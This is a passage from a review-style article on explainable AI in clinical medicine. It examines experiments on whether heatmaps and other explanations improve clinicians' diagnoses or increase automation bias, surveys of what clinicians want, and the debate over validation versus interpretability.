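The medical studies discussed here examined research models on stored data, and none used features to validate a product in use. Mu and Chen call their system a research-stage framework and ask for tests on future patients, with clinicians assessing the list of features behind each prediction. Metzger and colleagues, who are optimistic about the method, describe sparse autoencoders as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". In their view, features can suggest how a model might fail but can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

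Features could still help with validation indirectly, like the saliency map in the hypothetical hospital, by helping evaluators decide which patients to test separately. A feature's name only has to be accurate enough to lead them to the right test, and a wrong name would waste some of their time.

A file of named features that a vendor submits as proof would have to meet a higher standard, and it would be expensive to maintain. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one autoencoder costs $1,000 to $4,000 in computing, and each layer of interest needs its own. After a model update, the vendor would have to retrain the autoencoders and repeat the naming and the checks. If the features are as unstable as FlatASCEND's, most of the old file would not match the new one.

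## Experiments with clinicians who see the pictures

A faithful picture of a model's reasons helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to make better decisions. Researchers can test this by giving some clinicians the AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. They usually measure one or more of three outcomes: how accurate the clinicians' final answers are, how much they trust the AI, and how often they reject its advice when it is wrong. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and make another worse.

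If the AI's advice is right in a share p of cases, then

accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × r

where c is the clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right and r is their accuracy when it is wrong. Most AI tools are right far more often than wrong, so c counts for much more than r. Anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will therefore tend to raise accuracy, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad.

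*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a general experiment on how people use AI advice, found that written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overruled wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 63.9% to 67.2%. The paper counts this kind of gain as more "appropriate reliance", but warns that the explanations did not help people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

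Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily. It matters in medicine because hospitals often count on the doctor to catch the model's errors. In the invented hospital, the model misses half of the patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain. If a heatmap makes doctors more willing to accept a negative result, it harms these patients, even though the doctors' overall accuracy may rise because most of the other results are right. Questionnaires can measure whether heatmaps increase doctors' trust in the model, but not whether that trust is justified.

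### Heatmaps that pointed at the bones

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The FDA had asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians could review it, but nobody had shown that this works.

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients in 13 American states. Each worked through nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and participants judged separately how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The first two vignettes came without AI. Six more included AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately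 biased one. Heatmaps accompanied these predictions for 226 randomly chosen participants but not for the other 231. The advice in the last vignette came from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the team trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

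Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the predictions | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the good one. Heatmaps reduced that harm by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made matters slightly worse or recovered up to about two thirds of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The experiment can't rule out a partial benefit, but it makes a full recovery very unlikely. The extra 1.5 points that heatmaps seemed to add to the good model's benefit are also uncertain,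 because the intervals with and without heatmaps share about two thirds of their range.

Most of the loss was in specificity, which means that participants more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

This result is more worrying than a saliency method failing a laboratory test, because the heatmaps seem to have been faithful. The model relied on signs of age, and the maps highlighted them. The failure was in how clinicians interpreted the maps. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the picture and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who has never used a heatmap may not know that collar bones highlighted in yellow are a reason to discard the prediction.

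The participants were also younger than the average clinician, and most were not specialists in reading X-rays. Each saw only three predictions from a biased model. A developer who looked through fifty of these heatmaps and saw bones highlighted in every one would be much more likely to notice the bias. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard when clinicians use a model, but weaker evidence against using them for debugging.

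### Boxes and typical examples

In 2024, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-ray advice. Their participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were still in residency.

Each physician read eight X-rays in a working image viewer and then received advice from "ChestAId", described as a deep-learning tool that performed as well as experts. The tool did not exist, and the researchers supplied the advice themselves. It was right for six randomly chosen cases and wrong for the other two, and it came with a random confidence level between 65% and 94%. The physician could accept, modify or reject the advice.

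Half of the design used local explanations, which give the reason for one particular prediction. These were boxes around the suspicious part of the X-ray. The other half used global explanations, which describe how a tool works in general. These placed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. Three radiologists prepared both kinds.

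| Advice | Right diagnoses with boxes | Right diagnoses with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Boxes led to more accurate diagnoses when the advice was right (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests). Diagnoses were 2.5 points less accurate with boxes when the advice was wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The study had too few cases with wrong advice to show whether boxes reduce accuracy in such cases.

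The advice itself had a much larger effect than the explanation. Two of the eight X-rays showed a collapsed lung. When ChestAId gave the right diagnosis for these two, physicians got it right 95% of the time (297 of 313). When it suggested pneumonia instead, they got it right 23% of the time (26 of 115). Physicians were randomly assigned right or wrong advice, so the advice must have caused most of this difference. However, no group read the X-rays without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from right advice helping physicians and how much from wrong advice misleading them.

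Boxes also increased what the researchers call "simple trust", a measure of how quickly a physician's final diagnosis came into line with the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The overall result only just reached significance (p = 0.048), but it fits the time measurements. When the advice was right, physicians spent about 19 seconds on it with boxes and 23 seconds with typical examples. They seem not to have noticed these effects, since their ratings of the tool's usefulness and of their own confidence did not differ reliably between the two kinds of explanation. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, senior author Paul Yi warned that relying too much on the computer is a problem because AI is not always right.

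By the formula above, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses than typical examples unless the AI is wrong in more than three quarters of cases, even if the 2.5-point loss is real. A hospital concerned with average accuracy would therefore choose boxes. But it should choose neither if it expects its doctors to catch the AI's errors, because doctors shown either kind of explanation got about three quarters of diagnoses wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

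The effect of the boxes also depended on expertise. They helped physicians who weren't radiologists only when ChestAId expressed high confidence, and radiologists only when it expressed low confidence. But high-confidence advice also came with tighter boxes, so the effect of confidence can't be separated from the effect of box size. The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it.

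### Advice that is never wrong

Prinster and colleagues had no group that received advice without an explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison, using the same small set of X-rays. The 223 physicians saw half of the cases with arrows that a senior radiologist had added to point to the abnormality, and half without arrows. The software labelled the advice as coming from an AI for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others.

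Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the radiologists' gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The internal and emergency physicians also rated the advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when it had arrows. Neither group became noticeably more confident in its own diagnoses.

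All of the advice in this experiment was right, so a diagnosis counted as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it. The arrows may have worked simply by making people agree. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to study ideal conditions, and because they worried that an error among only eight cases would lead people to dismiss the adviser altogether. They don't claim that their participants could have spotted wrong advice, and many physicians had failed to do so in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, and likewise acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

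Such results can support a claim that explanations help doctors use good advice. They are not evidence about safety, although a vendor could easily cite them as if they were.

### Melanoma, with reasons in words

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered to the model's output but not which feature in that part mattered, so doctors may assume it was the one they expected. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this confirmation bias. For example, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted corner of a mole may assume that the model used it.

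Their system was meant to close this gap by naming characteristics that dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and marking where it finds them. The team trained it on images that dermatologists had annotated with such characteristics. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that 116 clinicians took part. They reported being more confident in their diagnoses, and trusting the system more, than when they used a conventional AI.

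The same group later pointed out that such ratings are subjective and that participants may give the answers they think the researchers expect. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnoses and then with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

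With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They had all seen every image once before the explanations appeared, so some of the average gain may come from a second look. An eye-tracker recorded more fixations, a sign of mental effort, when dermatologists disagreed with the AI. If disagreeing takes more effort, busy doctors may be more inclined to agree with it.

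### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how individuals differ. Nine sonographers and one junior doctor in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart, once without AI, once with a model's estimates, and once with both estimates and explanations.

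The explanations came from the model itself, a prototype network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images. Heatmaps showed the clinician which part of the new image the model had matched to which part of a training image of a fetus of known age. The researchers had simplified the network so that four such comparisons covered, on average, 80% of its reasoning.

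| | Without AI | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Own confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates clearly reduced the clinicians' error (p = 0.008). The explanations had no clear further effect on error (p = 0.6) or on agreement with the model, though confidence rose slightly. With the explanations, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but the clinician whose error grew most found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age. Another lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and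 stopped revealing its estimates.

Nicolson and colleagues separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They measure reliance by how far a clinician moves towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and then revises to 23, the weight given to the model's estimate is (20 − 23) / (20 − 24) = 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, not a significant difference. Trust may have fallen, as agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5 (p = 0.084).

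They also class moving towards the model's estimate as appropriate reliance if that estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one, and as over-reliance if it was further away. Not moving towards a better estimate is under-reliance. About two thirds of decisions were appropriate both with and without explanations. In the last round, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it.

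More trust would therefore have helped here. But sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus's head, not by judging its appearance, so none of them was an expert in the task. Ten participants are enough to show that people react differently, but too few to estimate how common each reaction is.

### Where saliency maps helped, and where they didn't

The best result for saliency maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024). Radiologists searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with the help of an AI. Those who saw only its output reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, and those who also saw saliency maps reached 83.8%, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

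Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased patients. If this figure is the sensitivity, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, and specificity must have risen from about 68% to 77%. This would make sense, because a radiologist can examine the spot highlighted in a false alarm and recognise, say, a blood vessel. When the AI misses a lesion, the map has nothing useful to highlight. Saliency maps may therefore help doctors reject false alarms without helping them find lesions the AI missed. For patients without a drain, a missed lesion is the more dangerous error.

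*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* relies on this experiment to argue that maps can help experts tell right outputs from wrong ones, even if they can't reliably reveal that a model uses a shortcut. The experiment supports that argument for lung lesions, but the result is hard to generalise because a lesion is small, visible and something a radiologist knows how to check. Jabbour's participants faced diagnoses that depend on the whole patient, and most had less training with X-rays.

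*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps accompanied the prediction. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. Only eight studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, and some of those were surveys or used participants without medical expertise.

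Weak study designs can make explanations look more useful than they are. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then read them again with Grad-CAM. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but the radiologists had already seen the images once, and the heatmaps also showed them where the model had detected a possible tumour. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports that 20 physicians' accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer rose from 57% to 65%. They received the model's predictions and SHAP explanations together, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

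### Trust as a result in its own right

Many studies treat more trust as a success. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to more trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. In one of the four, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had raised their trust. These counts don't measure whether the trust was deserved.

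*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* distinguishes perceived trust from justified trust and warns that persuasive saliency maps can hide a model's failures. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 still showed signs of over-reliance, automation bias or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

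Expertise may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diseases, in which lay people became more prone to automation bias when they saw explanations, including some written by a language model. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. The same paper concludes that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them to tell right advice from wrong. Senoner's radiologists are an exception to this tendency.

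The type of explanation probably matters too. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists could use marked lesions to catch local errors, such as a wrongly identified spot, but not to check the logic the AI had used to assign a cancer stage.

### Drawn, simulated and computed explanations

Only some of these experiments tested pictures computed from a model.

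| Experiment | Explanation | Change in accuracy compared with the advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmaps from trained models | 1.5 points better with the accurate model and 2.3 with the biased one, both uncertain |
| Prinster and colleagues | Boxes and examples that radiologists prepared for a fictional AI | No such comparison |
| Gaube and colleagues | Arrows from a radiologist | 5.7 points better for non-radiologists; 3.4 for radiologists, uncertain |
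| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Named characteristics and regions from a trained model | 2.8 points better |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Comparisons and heatmaps from the model | Error 1.4 days smaller, uncertain |
| Senoner and colleagues | Saliency maps | 4.7 points better |

A radiologist's arrow is close to an ideal explanation, since it points only at the abnormality. Real heatmaps are coarser and sometimes highlight the wrong place, so the experiments with arrows probably overestimate how much a real map helps when the advice is right. When the advice is wrong, they could underestimate it, because a radiologist who draws a box for a false diagnosis will choose a plausible spot, whereas a real map might highlight the shoulder and make the clinician suspicious. Jabbour's results suggest that one shouldn't count on a misplaced map to have this effect.

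### What a vignette can't reproduce

Nearly all of these clinicians worked online on selected cases, and they knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. Doctors responsible for real patients may check the advice more carefully, although they may check it less when they have many X-rays left at the end of a night shift. Prinster and colleagues say their set-up could not reproduce time pressure. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed images on their own devices, and accuracy was lower than in other recent work.

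The rate of wrong advice is also artificial. A quarter of ChestAId's suggestions were wrong, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's experiment came from a biased model. If a real tool errs once in fifty cases, doctors may get used to agreeing with it and miss a larger share of its errors. But they may also learn over several months that the tool is unreliable for, say, patients without a drain. An experiment with eight or nine cases can't measure these effects or show whether patients end up healthier.

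Longer studies in working hospitals would answer some of these questions. An easier improvement would be to add a control group that receives fake explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a control, in which the researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If doctors follow advice with shuffled reasons as readily as advice with real ones, the explanations are only reassuring them.

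## What clinicians say they need, and whether validation is enough

Many clinicians ask for explanations, although seeing one doesn't reliably improve their decisions. Interviews and surveys can show why clinicians want an explanation, but not whether it would help. Often, a performance test could serve the same purpose.

### Ten doctors in Toronto

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included an imagined case. In the intensive-care version, a model warns of an imminent cardiac arrest that the doctor had not suspected.

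The doctors saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. Four of them asked for the variables behind the model's output, which they could compare with their own reasoning. They had less use for a display of similar past patients, which might help with a difficult diagnosis but takes too long to read in an emergency. An explanation also had to lead to some action, so highlighting a patient's age would not help if the next step were the same at every age.

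However, much of what the clinicians counted as explanation was about performance. They wanted to know when the model was likely to fall short, and would accept a less accurate model if the reason for its weakness was clear. They regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. Sensitivity and specificity mattered for adopting a tool, but whether they kept using it would depend on how often it was right about their own patients.

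| What the doctors wanted to know | What could tell them |
|---|---|
| Which inputs led to this output | SHAP or a saliency map, if it is faithful |
| How certain the model is | Stated probabilities that someone has checked against actual frequencies |
| Where the model falls short | Test results for each group of patients |
| Whether it works for their own patients | A running count of right and wrong outputs at their hospital |

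Only the first row needs an explanation method. The study was small, and most of the doctors already knew something about machine learning, so it's better evidence of what clinicians can mean by "explanation" than of how many of them want one.

### Clinicians who have seen or used a system

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 interview and focus-group studies in which hospital staff had at least tried a system with explanations. Most of the systems were prototypes, and only one study used heatmaps of medical images. Staff found SHAP plots hard to read and preferred short, simple displays.

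The clinicians used the explanations mostly to "validate" outputs, by checking whether the explanations agreed with what they knew about the patient. Statistical validation tests the model on new patients and can show that the doctor is wrong. This check instead takes the doctor's knowledge as the standard, so a wrong output with a plausible explanation would pass.

Trust depended on other things too. One clinician wanted published, peer-reviewed evidence, and another described giving up on an alarm because it produced too many false positives.

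Experienced users also seem to learn a tool's weaknesses without any explanation. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI for chest X-rays for four years. One called heatmaps and confidence levels the most useful information on the screen, but also described learning what the tool often gets wrong and rechecking those findings. Another said they knew "which findings it's good or weak at". The interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps and confidence levels, so it is unclear how many radiologists would have mentioned them unprompted.

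In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only two said so for cases where it conflicted with their first impression. This is very different from the experiments in which physicians mostly followed wrong advice. Daily contact with the tool's errors may have made these radiologists sceptical (only 12 found its false alarms acceptably rare), or people may defer to software more than they realise, and a questionnaire can't show which explanation is right.

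Some clinicians don't want explanations at all. Most of those interviewed about heart tracings for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* had no particular wish to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One wanted "to know less" because clinicians are already overwhelmed with information. But their view depends on that guarantee, and nobody can guarantee high accuracy for every kind of patient.

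Others want explanations only for some tasks. A nurse quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for one when software predicts that a patient will move to another bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia. Clinicians also disagree about which explanations are good. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* measured agreement between pairs of clinicians with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three methods tested, so an explanation that satisfies one clinician may well not satisfy another.

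### How the question affects the answer

In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosing rare bone diseases*, 51 of 103 professionals called explainability very or extremely important. That answer was easy to give, because nobody had to give up any accuracy in exchange. It is also unclear whether they were thinking of a heatmap, a confidence score or a list of the model's known weaknesses.

The wording of a question can also push people towards a yes. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* introduced doctors to explainable AI, with Grad-CAM heatmaps of a brain tumour as an example, then asked whether adding explainability to black-box models would "build your confidence and make you feel more comfortable". The question mentions no drawback, and it measures how comfortable doctors expect to feel, which a misleading heatmap could improve just as well.

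The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. When asked what would help them adopt AI tools, 88% rated it important that a trusted body validates a tool's safety and efficacy and monitors it over time. Explanations were not among the other top requirements, which were data privacy, a channel for reporting problems, malpractice cover and integration with patient records. But a majority rated 19 of the 21 factors as important, so the 88% figure doesn't show what physicians would give up to get validation.

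Questions that forced a choice are more informative. When 422 physicians could pick up to two kinds of evidence they look for before using a tool, 50% chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose American clinical trials. When respondents ranked seven regulatory measures, 31% put clear rules on liability first, and monitoring after release had the second-best average rank. These answers concern AI in general, which more respondents used to summarise research (39%) than to assist with diagnosis (17%).

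How much patients and the public appear to value explainability depends on the format of the survey. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares two examples. In a dermatology survey, explainability accounted for 26.6% of patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. In British citizens' juries, where participants had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system, 86% to 92% chose accuracy for health care, but participants preferred explanations in areas such as criminal justice.

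The dermatology survey used conjoint analysis, in which people compare whole packages of features and the researchers work out how much each feature contributed. The usual formula is

importance of a feature = (value of its best level − value of its worst level) / (sum of these differences over all features)

The result therefore depends on which levels the researchers offer. Suppose an explanation is worth 3 points to a patient and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.5. If the packages range from 86% to 90% accuracy, accuracy contributes 2 points and the importance of explanation is 3/5, or 60%. If they range from 70% to 90%, accuracy contributes 10 points and the importance of explanation falls to 3/13, or 23%, even though the patient's preferences are the same.

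A survey could separate the two wishes by asking clinicians to choose between a heatmap for every patient and the tool's error counts for the last 500 patients at their hospital.

### The AMA asks for both

In June 2025, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy that calls for clinical AI tools to be explainable and to come with safety and efficacy data. Under the policy, a tool is explainable if it gives explanations that physicians and other qualified people can interpret and act on. An independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, should decide whether a tool qualifies, and a company's wish to protect its intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explanations. The delegates also said that explainability is no substitute for other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials.

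The main reason given in the report behind the policy is that clinicians without an explanation may feel compelled to act on information whose accuracy they can't assess. This assumes that an explanation would let them assess it, but the experiments with wrong advice give little reason to believe that. The definition also requires an explanation to be usable but doesn't mention faithfulness. A third party applying it literally could approve a clear and actionable heatmap that barely depends on the model.

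### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explainable AI is a false hope for decisions about individual patients. They don't object to explanations in principle, but they think current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people want from them in a single patient's case. They see rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve those aims, and therefore advise against requiring explainability for models in clinical use. Oakden-Rayner also led the study of collapsed lungs in which a review of errors, not a heatmap, revealed the problem with chest drains.

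In the same year, Babic, Gerke and colleagues published *Beware explanations from AI in health care* in *Science*. They describe the typical explanation as a second, simpler model fitted to the first model's outputs. The second model may reach those outputs in a different way, so the user gains only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the first model works. They also doubt that such explanations help with accountability. After an error, an investigator may have to combine partial explanations of several black-box components, and could end up further from finding the cause.

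The description fits LIME well. It fits Grad-CAM less well, because Grad-CAM uses the network's own activations and gradients, and it doesn't fit experiments that switch off an internal feature and measure the effect. The last two methods have other weaknesses, but their results depend causally on the model. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for researchers who use explanations to generate hypotheses that they then test. They oppose a rule that would make explanations a condition for selling a device. Instead, they want regulators to require more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and to look at how a system performs when its intended users operate it.

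### The comparison with medicines

Doctors used aspirin to treat pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Babic and colleagues point out that many physicians also know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and rely instead on the regulator's approval and other experts' scrutiny. Physicians could treat medical AI the same way.

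Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. A heatmap that highlights the right part of the lung can be similarly convincing, but only testing the results can show whether that confidence is justified.

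The comparison is weaker in three other respects. First, a tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas a model's input changes with the scanner, the staff and the local mix of patients. Drugs also work differently in different people, so the difference is one of degree, but it can be large. In the invented hospital, the chest-drain model found 86% of collapsed lungs where most patients had a drain and would find 59% where few did.

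Drugs and AI devices also differ in the quality of the evidence behind them. New drugs normally go through randomised trials that measure what happens to patients. As Babic and colleagues note, most AI devices on the American market in 2021 had been allowed onto it because they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. The comparison with drugs therefore supports trusting opaque models that have passed such trials, but few had by 2021.

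The third difference is that a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium has already made the diagnosis, while a diagnostic model supplies it. A laboratory test is a closer parallel. Doctors don't need to understand the chemistry of a troponin test, but they know that it measures troponin and that conditions other than a heart attack can raise it. With a neural network, nobody can be sure whether the output labelled "collapsed lung" partly measures the presence of a chest drain. Subgroup tests can check for this once someone has thought of drains, and an explanation may give them the idea.

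### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees with much of the criticism of explanations but concludes instead that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Rudin also shows a photograph of a dog for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

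Rudin calls it a myth that a model people can read must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs over 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and led to much larger gains.

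Another of Rudin's arguments applies to doctors, who often know something about a patient that isn't in the database. If a risk score uses five listed variables, a doctor can see that the patient's fall yesterday isn't one of them and adjust the estimate. With an opaque model, it's hard to know whether the score already reflects the fall indirectly.

The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables. For images, where deep learning has a large advantage, Rudin argues only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. One such form is a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples. Explanations from a network of this kind gave sonographers no clear benefit. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that simple models can't adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives the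 best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* questions whether simple models are as readable as they look. Someone who reads the reasons for a prediction off a decision tree may list many conditions that didn't affect it, so even a tree needs software to find the ones that did.

*Stop comparing spells*, which defends reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, considers a hard case in which a transparent model with five variables detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one with hundreds detects 85%. It argues that such gaps often arise because developers have invested too little in the transparent alternative. That may be true, but a hospital choosing between these two models today would still get warning of 100 more arrests in every 1,000 from the opaque one.

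Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, have a better answer, which is that patients benefit only if clinicians act on the warnings. If staff respond to 90% of the transparent model's correct warnings and 75% of the opaque model's, the shares of arrests that get a response are

0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% and 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.8%

and the less accurate model does more good. These response rates are invented, and clinicians might respond equally to both. But a trial that measured patients' outcomes with each model would settle the matter, so this defence of interpretability ends up relying on validation too.

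### The patient at hand

Validation measures a model's accuracy across groups of patients, but a doctor has to decide about one person. Suppose ten yes-or-no characteristics could affect that accuracy, such as whether the patient has a drain, has had lung surgery or was X-rayed in bed. These can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Testing the model on 200 patients with the condition for each combination would take 204,800 patients. Many combinations would be too rare to find 200 such patients, so there will always be some patients unlike any group tested.

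Defenders of explanations are right that this gap exists. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues write in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that understanding the rationale behind AI-driven decisions appears essential in critical care, though they acknowledge that the field lacks an agreed definition of explainability. But an explanation for an unusual patient needs testing as much as the prediction does. A saliency method that was faithful on ordinary X-rays may fail on an unusual one, and the doctor has no way to notice.

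*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who has examined the patient can weigh the software's output against other evidence, though this protects the patient only if the doctor is willing to overrule the software.

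Patients may also be owed reasons, apart from any legal right to them. A doctor can often give good reasons for a diagnosis without explaining the network, for instance by describing the examination and how often the software is right for similar patients. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

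Some decisions need more than validation. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that allocates a limited number of dialysis machines by predicting kidney damage. They would require an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate, because the allocation has to be fair as well as effective. The citizens' juries made a similar distinction when they chose accuracy for health care and explanations for criminal justice. A patient who is refused dialysis may accept that the prediction was accurate and still ask why predicted kidney damage should decide who gets a machine. The hospital can't answer that question with a heatmap or a validation study, so it has to give its own reasons for using that criterion.

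## What medical device regulators ask for

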